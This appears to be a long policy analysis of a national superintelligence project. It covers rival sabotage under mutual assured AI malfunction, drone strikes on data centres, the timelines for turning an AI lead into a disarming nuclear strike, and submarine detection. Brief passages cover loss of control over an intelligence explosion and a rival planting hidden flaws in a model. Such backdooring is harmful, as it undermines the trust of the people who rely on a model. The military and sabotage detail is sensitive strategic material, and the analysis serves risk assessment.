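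Ending publication could widen the gap further. Chinese laboratories save time by using proven methods from American papers and blog posts. But American laboratories also learn from Chinese ones, which publish efficient training methods along with their open models. If both sides stopped publishing, the country with more chips would probably lose less, because it can run more experiments of its own. Sudden silence could also alert rivals, as it alerted Flyorov in 1942.

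### The allies who make the chips

No country can build leading AI alone. The United States designs the best chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and depends on machines for this that only the Dutch company ASML can make. A state project would need both companies' continued cooperation to keep expanding, and their governments could ask for access to the AI in return.

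This dependence is especially risky because a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan could stop deliveries of new chips. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, so a short project might finish before the shortage hurt it, but a longer one would lose much of its advantage. Gladstone adds that American data centres rely on Chinese-made components, which could give Beijing a way to spy on them. Moving the supply chain to the United States would take years.

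The first Manhattan Project had similar trouble with allies. Fuchs came to Los Alamos as one of the scientists Britain sent to help build the bomb. In 1946 Congress cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain, which then built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. A government that shares its AI with the Netherlands, Taiwan and other partners gives spies more places to steal it from. If it refuses to share, those partners have less reason to keep supplying the project or to enforce its export controls against China.

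## Predicting whether rivals would sabotage the project

A rival that cannot copy or steal the project's AI could try to break it instead. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that it would, because superintelligence would put every other country at the mercy of the one that built it, or every country at the mercy of the AI if the builder lost control. A rival would therefore rather attack the project early than wait. It could do so because the data centres that train leading models are large, immobile and, at present, impossible to defend against the fastest missiles. A government that understood this would expect sabotage, and might decide not to seek a monopoly.

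This is the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attacker afterwards, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of making the project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage can therefore deter even if the target never learns who did it.

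An assessor should judge separately whether the threat of sabotage would deter a government and whether rivals would carry it out. A government might ignore the threat, begin the project and then lose its data centres. Evidence that MAIM would be a poor way to keep the peace therefore doesn't show that a state project would be safe from sabotage.

### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, on which each rung is more open and more dangerous than the one below.

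| Rung | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Delays nothing by itself |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often | Developers can return to an earlier saved copy |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling data centres or power plants, deleting code | Operators can make repairs, and the target may retaliate |
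| Physical strikes | Attacking data centres or the power plants that supply them | Could start a war |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Could lead to nuclear war |

Climbing slowly gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether quiet methods are enough.

The same paper maps how an American superintelligence project could end.

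| Does China sabotage it? | Who gets ahead? | Does the leader control its intelligence explosion? | Does it get a superweapon? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | – | Escalation |
| No | United States | No | – | Human extinction |
| No | United States | Yes | Yes | The US crushes China |
| No | United States | Yes | No | Escalation |
| No | China | No | – | Human extinction |
| No | China | Yes | Yes | China crushes the US |
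| No | China | Yes | No | Escalation |

Only one of the seven endings achieves the project's goal, but the endings are not equally likely, so the chance of success is not necessarily one in seven. "Escalation" also covers a wide range of outcomes. In the paper's example, the United States stays ahead without gaining a superweapon, and Beijing condemns the attempt. The map leaves out two other plausible endings, in which sabotage only delays the project or leads Washington to negotiate.

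### Whether rivals would see the project

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. For a state project, these reduce to four: rivals must see the project, recognise when it becomes dangerous, be able to do it lasting damage, and convince the state running it that they would.

The data centres are easy to see. Epoch AI tracks the largest American sites using satellite images, permits and company announcements, and estimates their power from the cooling equipment outside. A gigawatt data centre has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat, which is hard to hide even underground. Hendrycks and colleagues think building one underground could take three to five times as long as building it on the surface. Companies need about two years to build a gigawatt site on the surface, so an underground one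 could take six to ten years, and rivals could see the work during that time.

Rivals would find it much harder to see what the chips were doing. Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or running thousands of AI researchers, and software can be improved without any new construction. Rivals would have to rely on spies and hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja think these would succeed, because security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax".

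A state project would probably change that. It would need RAND's highest level of security to keep its lead, but the better its security became, the more its rivals would have to guess. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI [artificial superintelligence] Deterrence*, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) therefore suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of security.

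Hendrycks and colleagues hope inspections could solve this problem. An AI might examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project broke the agreed rules. MIRI calls the plan circular because a rival would have to threaten an attack to win access, but without access it could not detect the activity it was threatening to attack over.

### Whether they would know when to act

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals should act when a project begins an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that AI development has no clear equivalent of a missile launch. A project could hand over its research to AI a little at a time, so no single step would seem worth a war.

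Waiting for certainty could be disastrous for the rival. In the Forethought model, ten doublings of software efficiency take about ten months at r = 2, but the first three take nearly seven of those months. A rival that waited for three doublings would have just over three months to prevent the other seven doublings. At r = 1.2, it would have almost 11 months.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years, and that a vague threat can still deter. Nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. But a rival might not notice a laboratory automating its last few research tasks, which would be much less visible than a national blackout.

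A state project would give rivals a clearer signal than private companies do. They would notice if Washington merged the leading firms, moved their researchers to a guarded site and withdrew the best models from sale. They could treat those decisions as the point of danger without knowing anything about the software. MIRI also prefers early warning signs, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. These are easier to monitor, but a rule based on them would also hold back useful AI.

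Governments have attacked a project they feared without knowing how advanced it was. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked equipment at Vemork, a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. Production resumed within months, so American bombers attacked the plant in November. In February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry that was taking heavy water to Germany.

China does not seem to feel that kind of fear yet. In his 2026 RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He largely agrees, and expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly over many small steps. MIRI noted in 2025 that neither country seemed to be sabotaging the other's AI, apart from American export controls. This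 is reassuring about the present, but we can infer little from it about how China would react to a merger whose stated goal was to beat it.

### Whether the damage would last

Cyberattacks would probably slow a project rather than stop it. MIRI points out that developers watch a model's training closely and can restart from the last good copy. Attacks on hardware may also reach only part of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games that MIRI draws on, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

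In a subtler approach that Delaney describes, China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or simply claim to have done so, which might make the United States hesitate to use the model for sensitive work. This could be especially effective against a disarming strike, because a president would have to trust that complicated new weapons would work the first time.

Physical attacks would do more damage, but RAND researchers doubt they could do enough. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) responded to the MAIM proposal with an objection that Mazarr restates in a later essay, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

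A rival might not need to hit hundreds of sites. If the project used 27 million H100-equivalents, as in Berg and Ho's estimate, eight sites could hold them all, provided each was as large as Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to be in January 2028. Smaller sites would mean more targets, and the government could move the work to ordinary cloud data centres. But the number of sites able to run the largest experiments would probably be closer to a dozen than to several hundred.

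### Data centres in the wars of 2026

Two wars provide evidence of how well data centres survive an attack. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) describes the resulting failures in banking and payments.

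Cloud companies usually keep several separate sites in each region so that one can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this backup failed because the attack knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once.

Iran struck again over the following weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* dates the last reported strike to early April. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that at the end of that month, Amazon expected repairs to take several months. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that one site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months after the first strikes. Fire had damaged both sites, and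 the water used to put it out did more damage than the fire.

Customers recovered much faster than the buildings. Mint's *Decoded* quotes Amazon as saying in September that most customers had resumed work in other regions, although it could not restore data that existed only at two of the damaged sites. An AI project that kept copies of its models elsewhere would similarly lose computing power but keep its research.

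In October, Ukrainian drones reportedly hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Mint notes that they housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace because of export restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the attack put several modules out of operation at a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, though it was not yet certain that Ukraine had meant to hit the data centre.

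These attacks support an important claim by Hendrycks and colleagues, that drones can close a data centre for months. But Amazon was making repairs in a region where fighting could resume at any time, so recovery might be quicker in a peaceful country. The Gulf sites also lie within 200 miles of Iran, while China is thousands of miles from the main American data centres. A long-range missile flying towards the United States would look much the same on American radar whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear.

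An outage at some of a project's sites can also delay the project by less time than the outage lasts. If a project with ten equal sites lost one for six months, it would lose only about 18 days' worth of its total computing power. It would have to lose five sites for six months to fall three months behind, assuming its work could move freely between the rest.

### Whether the target would believe the threat

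China would have to consider how the United States might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Missile strikes on American soil would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might prefer the uncertain risk of American domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected that choice could dismiss China's threat as a bluff.

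The RAND researchers raise a different problem. A state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. Suppose the project costs 1 unit and success is worth 10. A government that cared only about the average result would go ahead unless sabotage had more than a 90% chance of succeeding. If successful sabotage also led to a wider conflict in which the government would lose another 10 units, a 45% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter it.

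This is why MIRI fears that MAIM would shift from denial to punishment. A rival unsure it could stop the project would have to threaten something worse, and such threats are harder to control. Mazarr repeats the RAND team's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's AI with growing suspicion and may start a war by mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because a state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. Both replies are reasonable, but in the first they concede that frightened states might attack too early or on poor information, which weakens the claim that MAIM would keep the peace.

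Some RAND researchers would rather make sabotage less tempting. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while spreading out and protecting their own data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry. But if a country is seeking a monopoly, rivals could see the same protection as preparation for a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as evidence of hostile intent.

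### How many attacks it would take

Suppose the project starts with the present American lead of seven months, and each successful attack delays it by three months. The rival would need three successful attacks to pull ahead, because two would still leave the project one month ahead, while a third would put it two months behind.

The rival would also need the attacks to succeed in time. If the project would take 12 months without interference, the first successful attack must come before month 12. That delays the finish to month 15, so the second must come before then, and the third before month 18. The third delays the finish to month 21, so the rival, which was seven months behind, finishes first, in month 19. The delays add up only if each attack comes after the project has recovered from the last. Two attacks that stop the same work during the same three months delay the project by three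 months, not six.

A rival can prevent a disarming strike without erasing the whole lead. In the earlier example, the attacker needed a lead of more than 12 months to field its weapons in time. The table applies that threshold to the present lead and to the estimated leads of 16 and 22 months for a merged project.

| Starting lead | Successful attacks needed to erase it | Successful attacks needed to cut it to 12 months or less |
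|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 | None |
| 16 months | 6 | 2 |
| 22 months | 8 | 4 |

Some attempts would fail. If each has an even chance of success, a rival that makes six attempts has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least three times. If each has a 30% chance, that figure falls to about 26%. The project's government could also retaliate. If both sides delayed each other equally, as in the war games, the lead would stay at seven months however many attacks there were.

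The calculation fits China, which could use the delay to catch up. Russia has no comparable AI industry, so it would still be far behind when the project recovered. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state in that position might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt the project nor steal its models.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

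However, the project could lose its lead without the United States backing down. The first two figures alone give a 42% chance of a delay of at least six months, which is nearly all of the present lead. On Delaney's figures, the chance that rivals fail to stop the project is about 75% if only an American retreat counts as stopping it, and 58% if a six-month delay also counts. These are one researcher's guesses about American AI development in general, and an openly declared race for superintelligence would probably make sabotage more likely.

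Sabotage is also more likely the better the AI seems to be at finding submarines and stopping missiles, because a rival will take greater risks to destroy it. A rival that trusts its nuclear forces to survive has less reason to attack, but if it is right, the project cannot disarm it. The project would therefore have its best chance against a rival that wrongly believed its forces would survive.

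## Timing the step from an AI lead to working weapons

A state whose AI project survives sabotage must still design, test, build and deploy new weapons, and its rivals can use that time to make their nuclear forces harder to destroy. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on how many months or years the leader takes to turn AI progress into a military advantage, and how long the threatened states take to adapt. If the leader is faster, its rivals are vulnerable until they catch up.

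A window could open if AI improved very suddenly or if a rival's bureaucracy was slow. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Soviet Union took a long time to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy became better at tracking them than most people realised. Winter-Levy said that even then the Navy never came close to making a disarming strike possible.

### What rivals would notice

Rivals can see a state's new satellites and interceptors, but they may not notice when it gets better at analysing data it already has. Better analysis could help it find mobile missile launchers. American satellites, aircraft and listening stations probably collect far more data than human analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can get pictures to train an AI to recognise them.

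The table compares the two routes with invented numbers. In both, the rival needs 30 months to adapt once it notices the threat.

| | New satellites and interceptors | Better analysis of existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker is ready | Month 48 | Month 12 |
| Rival notices | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| Rival has adapted | Month 42 | Month 54 |
| Window | None | 42 months |

The hidden route looks much better for the attacker, but analysis cannot find a submarine that no sensor has detected or stop a missile in flight. Only the parts of the plan that depend on software alone can benefit from the longer window, so an assessor should ask how much of the plan they make up.

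Some scientific work could also stay hidden. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside. It notes that British intelligence invented public-key cryptography years before academics published it. A good enough AI might also work out a rival's technical secrets without stealing any documents. But a state that learned how to build a better sensor this way would still have to build it.

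Armed forces also take time to absorb new technology. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Winter-Levy expects testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to lag well behind any breakthrough, especially for an operation with thousands of steps and no room for error.

### The limit set by testing and building

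Suppose a weapons programme takes 12 years, of which 60% is design and 40% is testing and building. Design then takes 7.2 years and the physical work takes 4.8. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the programme takes about 5.5 years:

7.2 ÷ 10 + 4.8 = 5.52

Even if design took no time, the programme would still take 4.8 years. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it applies to AI research too. The table also shows the effect of faster physical work.

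| Years to finish | Testing and building at today's speed | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design at today's speed | 12.0 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Design ten times as fast | 5.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Design takes no time | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Once design is ten times as fast, speeding it up further saves less than nine months. Doubling the speed of testing and building saves 2.4 years. A state project that put all its effort into smarter AI and none into factories and test ranges would miss the larger time saving.

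The example assumes that each stage waits for the one before, but a government in a hurry can overlap them and replace some tests with good simulations. The United States began its Polaris submarine missile programme in late 1956 and sent the first armed submarine on patrol in November 1960, about four years later, without AI. But engineers later found that a faulty safety device could have stopped many of the missiles' warheads from exploding. A deterrent can still work with some duds because the enemy doesn't know which ones they are. Since a disarming strike leaves far less room for failure, its planners would have more reason to take time for testing.

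The usual reply is that advanced AI would speed up physical work too. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in 2025 that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They thought robot-run factories could then build copies of themselves about once a year. Nobody has built such a factory, and even this growth rate might be too slow. An industry that makes 1,000 interceptors a year and doubles its output annually needs six to seven years to make 100,000. If it starts at 10,000 a year, it needs a little over three. A country with a large industrial base before its AI breakthrough would therefore have a big advantage over one that had to build the factories first.

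### Pimpale's estimate of two to five years

The most detailed public attempt to put dates on the step from an AI lead to working weapons is a 2026 study by Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. Its scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace. Either the United States or China is well ahead, and Russia, which has no significant AI industry, appears only as a possible victim. The scenario also assumes that all three countries keep their present systems of government and broadly the same policies.

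In this scenario, AI does almost all routine office work and most programming. It works around the clock and shares what it learns with other copies, but it need not be superintelligent. People still run the experiments and do whatever else AI is worse at. Pimpale expects AI to help most with software and electronics. He is less sure about mechanical design because today's models are poor at physical reasoning, though he thinks developers could fix this with better training data.

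The table shows where he expects cheap AI engineering to make a disarming strike affordable.

| Task | What AI would make affordable or better | Time | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying launch on warning | Cyber operations; most of the other tools already exist | No estimate | Keeping months of preparation secret |
| Finding submarines | Large satellite constellations and underwater drones | 2–4 years | Mass-producing the sensors |
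| Finding mobile launchers | Constant satellite coverage and automated image analysis | No estimate | Tunnels and decoys, which rivals can build fairly quickly |
| Striking accurately | Better guidance, so that smaller warheads suffice | No estimate | Affects willingness to strike more than feasibility |
| Stopping surviving missiles | Thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit | 3–5 years | Mass production, and construction that everyone can see |

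Overall, he estimates that a state could "break out" two to five years after it gained a sufficient lead in AI, but he doesn't say how large that lead must be. The estimates of a lead given earlier range from seven to 22 months, all shorter than his minimum of two years. A rival 16 months behind would reach the leader's starting level of AI with eight months left in a two-year programme, or 44 months left in a five-year one.

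Pimpale argues that the lead would grow, because the country with better AI would also improve its AI faster. His estimate therefore depends on this feedback loop in AI research more than its modest scenario suggests.

The lower end of his range also requires much faster physical work. In the 12-year example, with design ten times as fast, a state could finish in five years by testing and building only slightly faster than today. To finish in two years, it would have to test and build almost four times as fast. Pimpale writes in his shorter article that the forecast does not depend on progress in robotics. That is more plausible for five years than for two, although a state improving an existing satellite or missile would have less to test than one developing a new one.

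The same limit applies to money. Strategists compare weapons by their cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins the spending race. The side building interceptors would win if AI cut their price a hundredfold, to $100,000, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold cut. That would make the two weapons cost the same, so the rival could keep building missiles if it had the money.

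His evidence for the tenfold figure comes from the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending and administration another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% goes on making and launching the product. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to cut the cost of making and launching by roughly 70–80%.

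Pimpale thinks much of that cost is really the cost of engineering work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. The difference pays mainly for research and for qualification testing, which he expects to become cheaper. His argument is convincing for components made in small numbers but less so for testing, since someone still has to shake, heat and freeze the device.

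He acknowledges other gaps. The study is qualitative because governments classify much of the data a calculation would need. He examines whether a strike is technically possible and mostly leaves out whether a leader would order one. He says little about Britain and France, although an attacker might have to disarm them too. He admits that much manufacturing knowledge exists only in workers' heads and may be hard to automate.

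Two parts of the plan also conflict. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and few submarines are at sea. But he also says missile defence makes the scheme viable, and nobody could hide the construction of 100,000 orbiting interceptors. A rival that saw them going up would have years to raise its alert level, and the attacker would lose the peacetime conditions it was counting on. He recognises that missile defence fits an open build-up better than a secret one, and his estimate of two to five years depends on the attacker answering each countermeasure faster than the rival can devise the next.

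### A century of science in ten years

Submarines show why slow replacement matters. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which would produce a century's worth of ordinary progress by 2040. The last of the 12 Columbia-class missile submarines that the US Navy plans to build would not yet have made its first deployment by then. The science of detecting it would already be 50 years ahead of what planners expected at the end of its service life.

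They offer this as an illustration and do not predict dates. It also assumes that the whole process of discovery, including sea trials, speeds up tenfold. If 40% of the work still ran at today's pace, as in the weapons example, ten years would produce about 22 years of progress instead of 100. Sensors in 2040 would then match what planners now expect in about 2052. That is well within the submarines' service life, so designers already have to allow for that much progress.

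How much AI will speed up science is disputed. Pruet and colleagues quote the chief executive of Microsoft, which sells AI, as wanting to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer. The paper concedes that very few measurements of AI's effect on science exist so far.

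The hull is the hardest part of a submarine force to change. Pimpale expects a new class of submarine to take five to seven years even if AI does nearly all the design. A navy that discovered its boats were easier to find would have to rely at first on new patrol routes, decoys and escorts, which it could change much sooner.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

All these estimates concern weapons that someone can already describe. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of RAND, Mitre (2025) put the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" first among the dangers. His example was an AI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computer defences that it enabled a "splendid first cyber strike". He advised the government to let military staff experiment with advanced AI, to search for routes to such a weapon and to plan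 for China finding one first.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, is much more doubtful. He argues that every innovation in war provokes a counter, as drones in Ukraine led both sides to use jamming and netting. He also argues that firepower between advanced armies is so heavy that any valuable new system would need constant replacement, so manufacturing capacity would limit its effect. He thinks AI could not reliably reach computers that have no connection to outside networks. Pimpale disagrees, because Stuxnet got into such computers. But an attacker would need to be confident of reaching every important disconnected network at the right moment.

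Weisiger's case for the survival of nuclear deterrence is good evidence about known weapons but weak evidence about unknown ones. He writes that a disarming strike makes no sense where weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, but a wonder weapon would matter because it changed one of those conditions.

An assessor should give the unknown weapon its own modest probability and keep it separate from the other routes. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that a state fields known systems before its rivals adapt, and a 5% chance that it finds a wonder weapon instead. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 14.5%:

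1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145

If satellites would take too long and someone replies that a superintelligence would think of something else, they should at least say whether the new weapon needs factories, how its owner would test it and whether rivals would see it. Otherwise, an unknown weapon could be used to answer every objection. The atomic bomb was about the closest thing to a wonder weapon in history, and it still took more than six years to get from the discovery of fission to Hiroshima. Malicious software needs no factory, which makes Mitre's example the most plausible kind of surprise. But it is very hard to test, because trying it on the real target could look like the start of an attack.

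### How rivals could adapt

A threatened state does not need AI as good as the attacker's to respond. Many of the countermeasures Winter-Levy and Lalwani described to 80,000 Hours are simple, such as hanging nets over roads or making launchers drive faster. The table roughly compares the main options.

| Response | Cost | Speed | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | High | Years | More weapons to move, guard and maintain |
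| Decoys, netting and tunnels | Low for decoys and netting, higher for tunnels | Weeks to years | Low |
| Higher alert | Low at first, but hard on crews and equipment over time | Hours to days | Crashes, and launches after false alarms |
| Delegated launch authority | Very low | Days to weeks | A launch by mistake or without permission |
| Exotic delivery systems | High | Years | Poorly tested nuclear weapons, some without crews |

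The Pentagon's estimates imply that China added nearly 80 warheads a year between 2020 and 2025. At that rate, it would add roughly 150 to 400 more during Pimpale's two to five years. They would help most if China spread them over more launchers, since a hundred warheads in one depot are a single target. Pimpale thinks a build-up would work at first but eventually become too expensive to continue as the attacker's costs fell.

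Raising the alert is much quicker. A state can send its launchers out of their garrisons and its spare submarines to sea before the attacker has finished a single new factory. But a state that fears losing its weapons on the ground also has more reason to launch on warning, and warning systems sometimes give false alarms. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at night saying that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported it as a malfunction.

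If a hair-trigger alert raised the chance of an accidental nuclear launch from 0.1% to 1% a year, the chance over ten years would rise from about 1% to nearly 10%. A state would accept that risk only if it believed the danger of a disarming attack was greater. The country running the AI project would share the risk, since the missiles would be aimed at it.

Delegating launch authority protects against an attack on leaders or their communications. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as a way to trigger retaliation automatically, whereas Pimpale believes it passed the decision to officers in a bunker. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*,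 notes that specialists also disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed.

Horowitz expects states that trust their second strike to be more careful about using AI in their nuclear forces, and those that doubt it to take greater risks. He acknowledges that evidence is still scarce because militaries have only begun to make these choices. If Horowitz, Goldstein and Salib are right about how threatened states behave, a project could raise the danger of nuclear war years before it produced a usable weapon.

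Exotic weapons are the least certain response. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences and that Russia says can travel thousands of miles. Pimpale doubts that it would matter much, because it can reach only coastal targets, which defenders could guard with sonar and ordinary torpedoes. He takes more seriously the threat that a state would set off bombs on its own soil to spread fallout abroad, though most of the fallout would land on that state.

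Whether Pimpale or Winter-Levy is right depends on which side can adapt faster after the first countermeasure. Suppose a rival introduces a new type of decoy every nine months. If the attacker can learn to recognise each type in three months by retraining its software, it can identify the decoys for six months out of every nine. If it needs a new sensor that takes 12 months to build and launch, it never catches up. Better AI helps greatly with retraining software but much less with building and launching sensors. Geist's argument about deception, which Perry World House summarises, suggests that AI could also help the rival change its decoys more often.

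Rivals may also start adapting before the attacker has built anything. Horowitz describes an early period of hype in which people think a new technology works better than it does. If a government announced a project to achieve military supremacy, the announcement alone could frighten its rivals into dispersing their forces. The government could then lose months of its lead before its engineers had designed the first sensor.

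## Assessing the search for submarines and mobile missiles

An attacker already knows where its rival's silos and airfields are, so a disarming strike depends mainly on finding submarines and mobile launchers. Both survive by moving and hiding, but launchers move quickly on land while submarines move slowly under the sea.

How hard a submarine is to find depends partly on where it patrols (Cote 2019). Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that American missile submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Russian and Chinese submarines mostly stay in "bastions", seas near home where friendly aircraft, ships and mines can threaten forces searching for them. A Chinese state project would therefore have to search the open ocean for American submarines, while an American project would have to search smaller, heavily defended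 seas.

### Listening for a submarine

Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It gives the direction of the noise but not its distance, so a hunter has to manoeuvre or compare directions from several places. Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. It works even against a silent boat, but the boat can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the hunter can detect the boat.

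The range of passive sonar depends heavily on the submarine's speed, and missile submarines on patrol move slowly. Stefanick reports Chinese naval researchers' estimates for American equipment in the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometres wide between two Japanese islands. Microphones towed behind a ship would detect a fast submarine at 3–49 kilometres but a slow one at only 1–6. Large arrays fixed to the seabed would detect a fast submarine at 50–90 kilometres and a slow one at 5–63.

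Detection range also depends on conditions in the sea. Background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, part of a Russian bastion, growing shipping has recently raised the noise by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in sound power. Warmer water also makes detection harder in most of the areas that *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines. Sonar can give little warning even at very short range, as when a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

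### Signals other than sound

| Method | What it detects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Electric sensors | Weak electric fields from the different metals in a hull | Range of tens of metres |
| Magnetic sensors | The steel hull's distortion of the Earth's magnetic field | Range of about 1 km, though some claim 6 km for new quantum sensors |
| Radar satellites | Faint wakes that reach the surface | Weak wakes from slow, deep submarines; strong winds |
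| Laser satellites | Light reflected from objects in the upper ocean | Cloud, which covers 50–80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait |
| Underwater drones | Whatever their short-range sensors can pick up | Energy, noise and communications |

A submarine's magnetic disturbance falls with the cube of distance, so at 6 kilometres it is 216 times weaker than at 1 kilometre. Stefanick points out that a sensor sensitive enough to detect such a weak signal would be easy to fool with a decoy.

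Hopes of finding submarines rest mostly on radar satellites because they can cover large areas at night and through cloud. A moving submarine stirs up the water behind it, and the disturbance can spread to the surface. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into one detailed image, can sometimes show the resulting pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union began studying this in the 1970s. In both Chinese simulations and published American work, the chance of detection falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep. Stefanick knows of no evidence that a radar satellite could reliably find a missile submarine on patrol without many false alarms.

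Underwater drones could carry sensors close enough to submarines to detect them. But Chinese naval researchers calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which would take about 12 days. Missile submarines can stay submerged for months, so drones would have to follow them in relays.

Each drone would need to call its replacement without alerting the submarine. Stefanick estimates that if drones can communicate over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones spaced 10 kilometres apart. Doubling the range would cut the number to 25,000. Covering a 3-million-square-kilometre bastion would take 30,000 at the original spacing, but the defender could hunt the drones close to its own coast.

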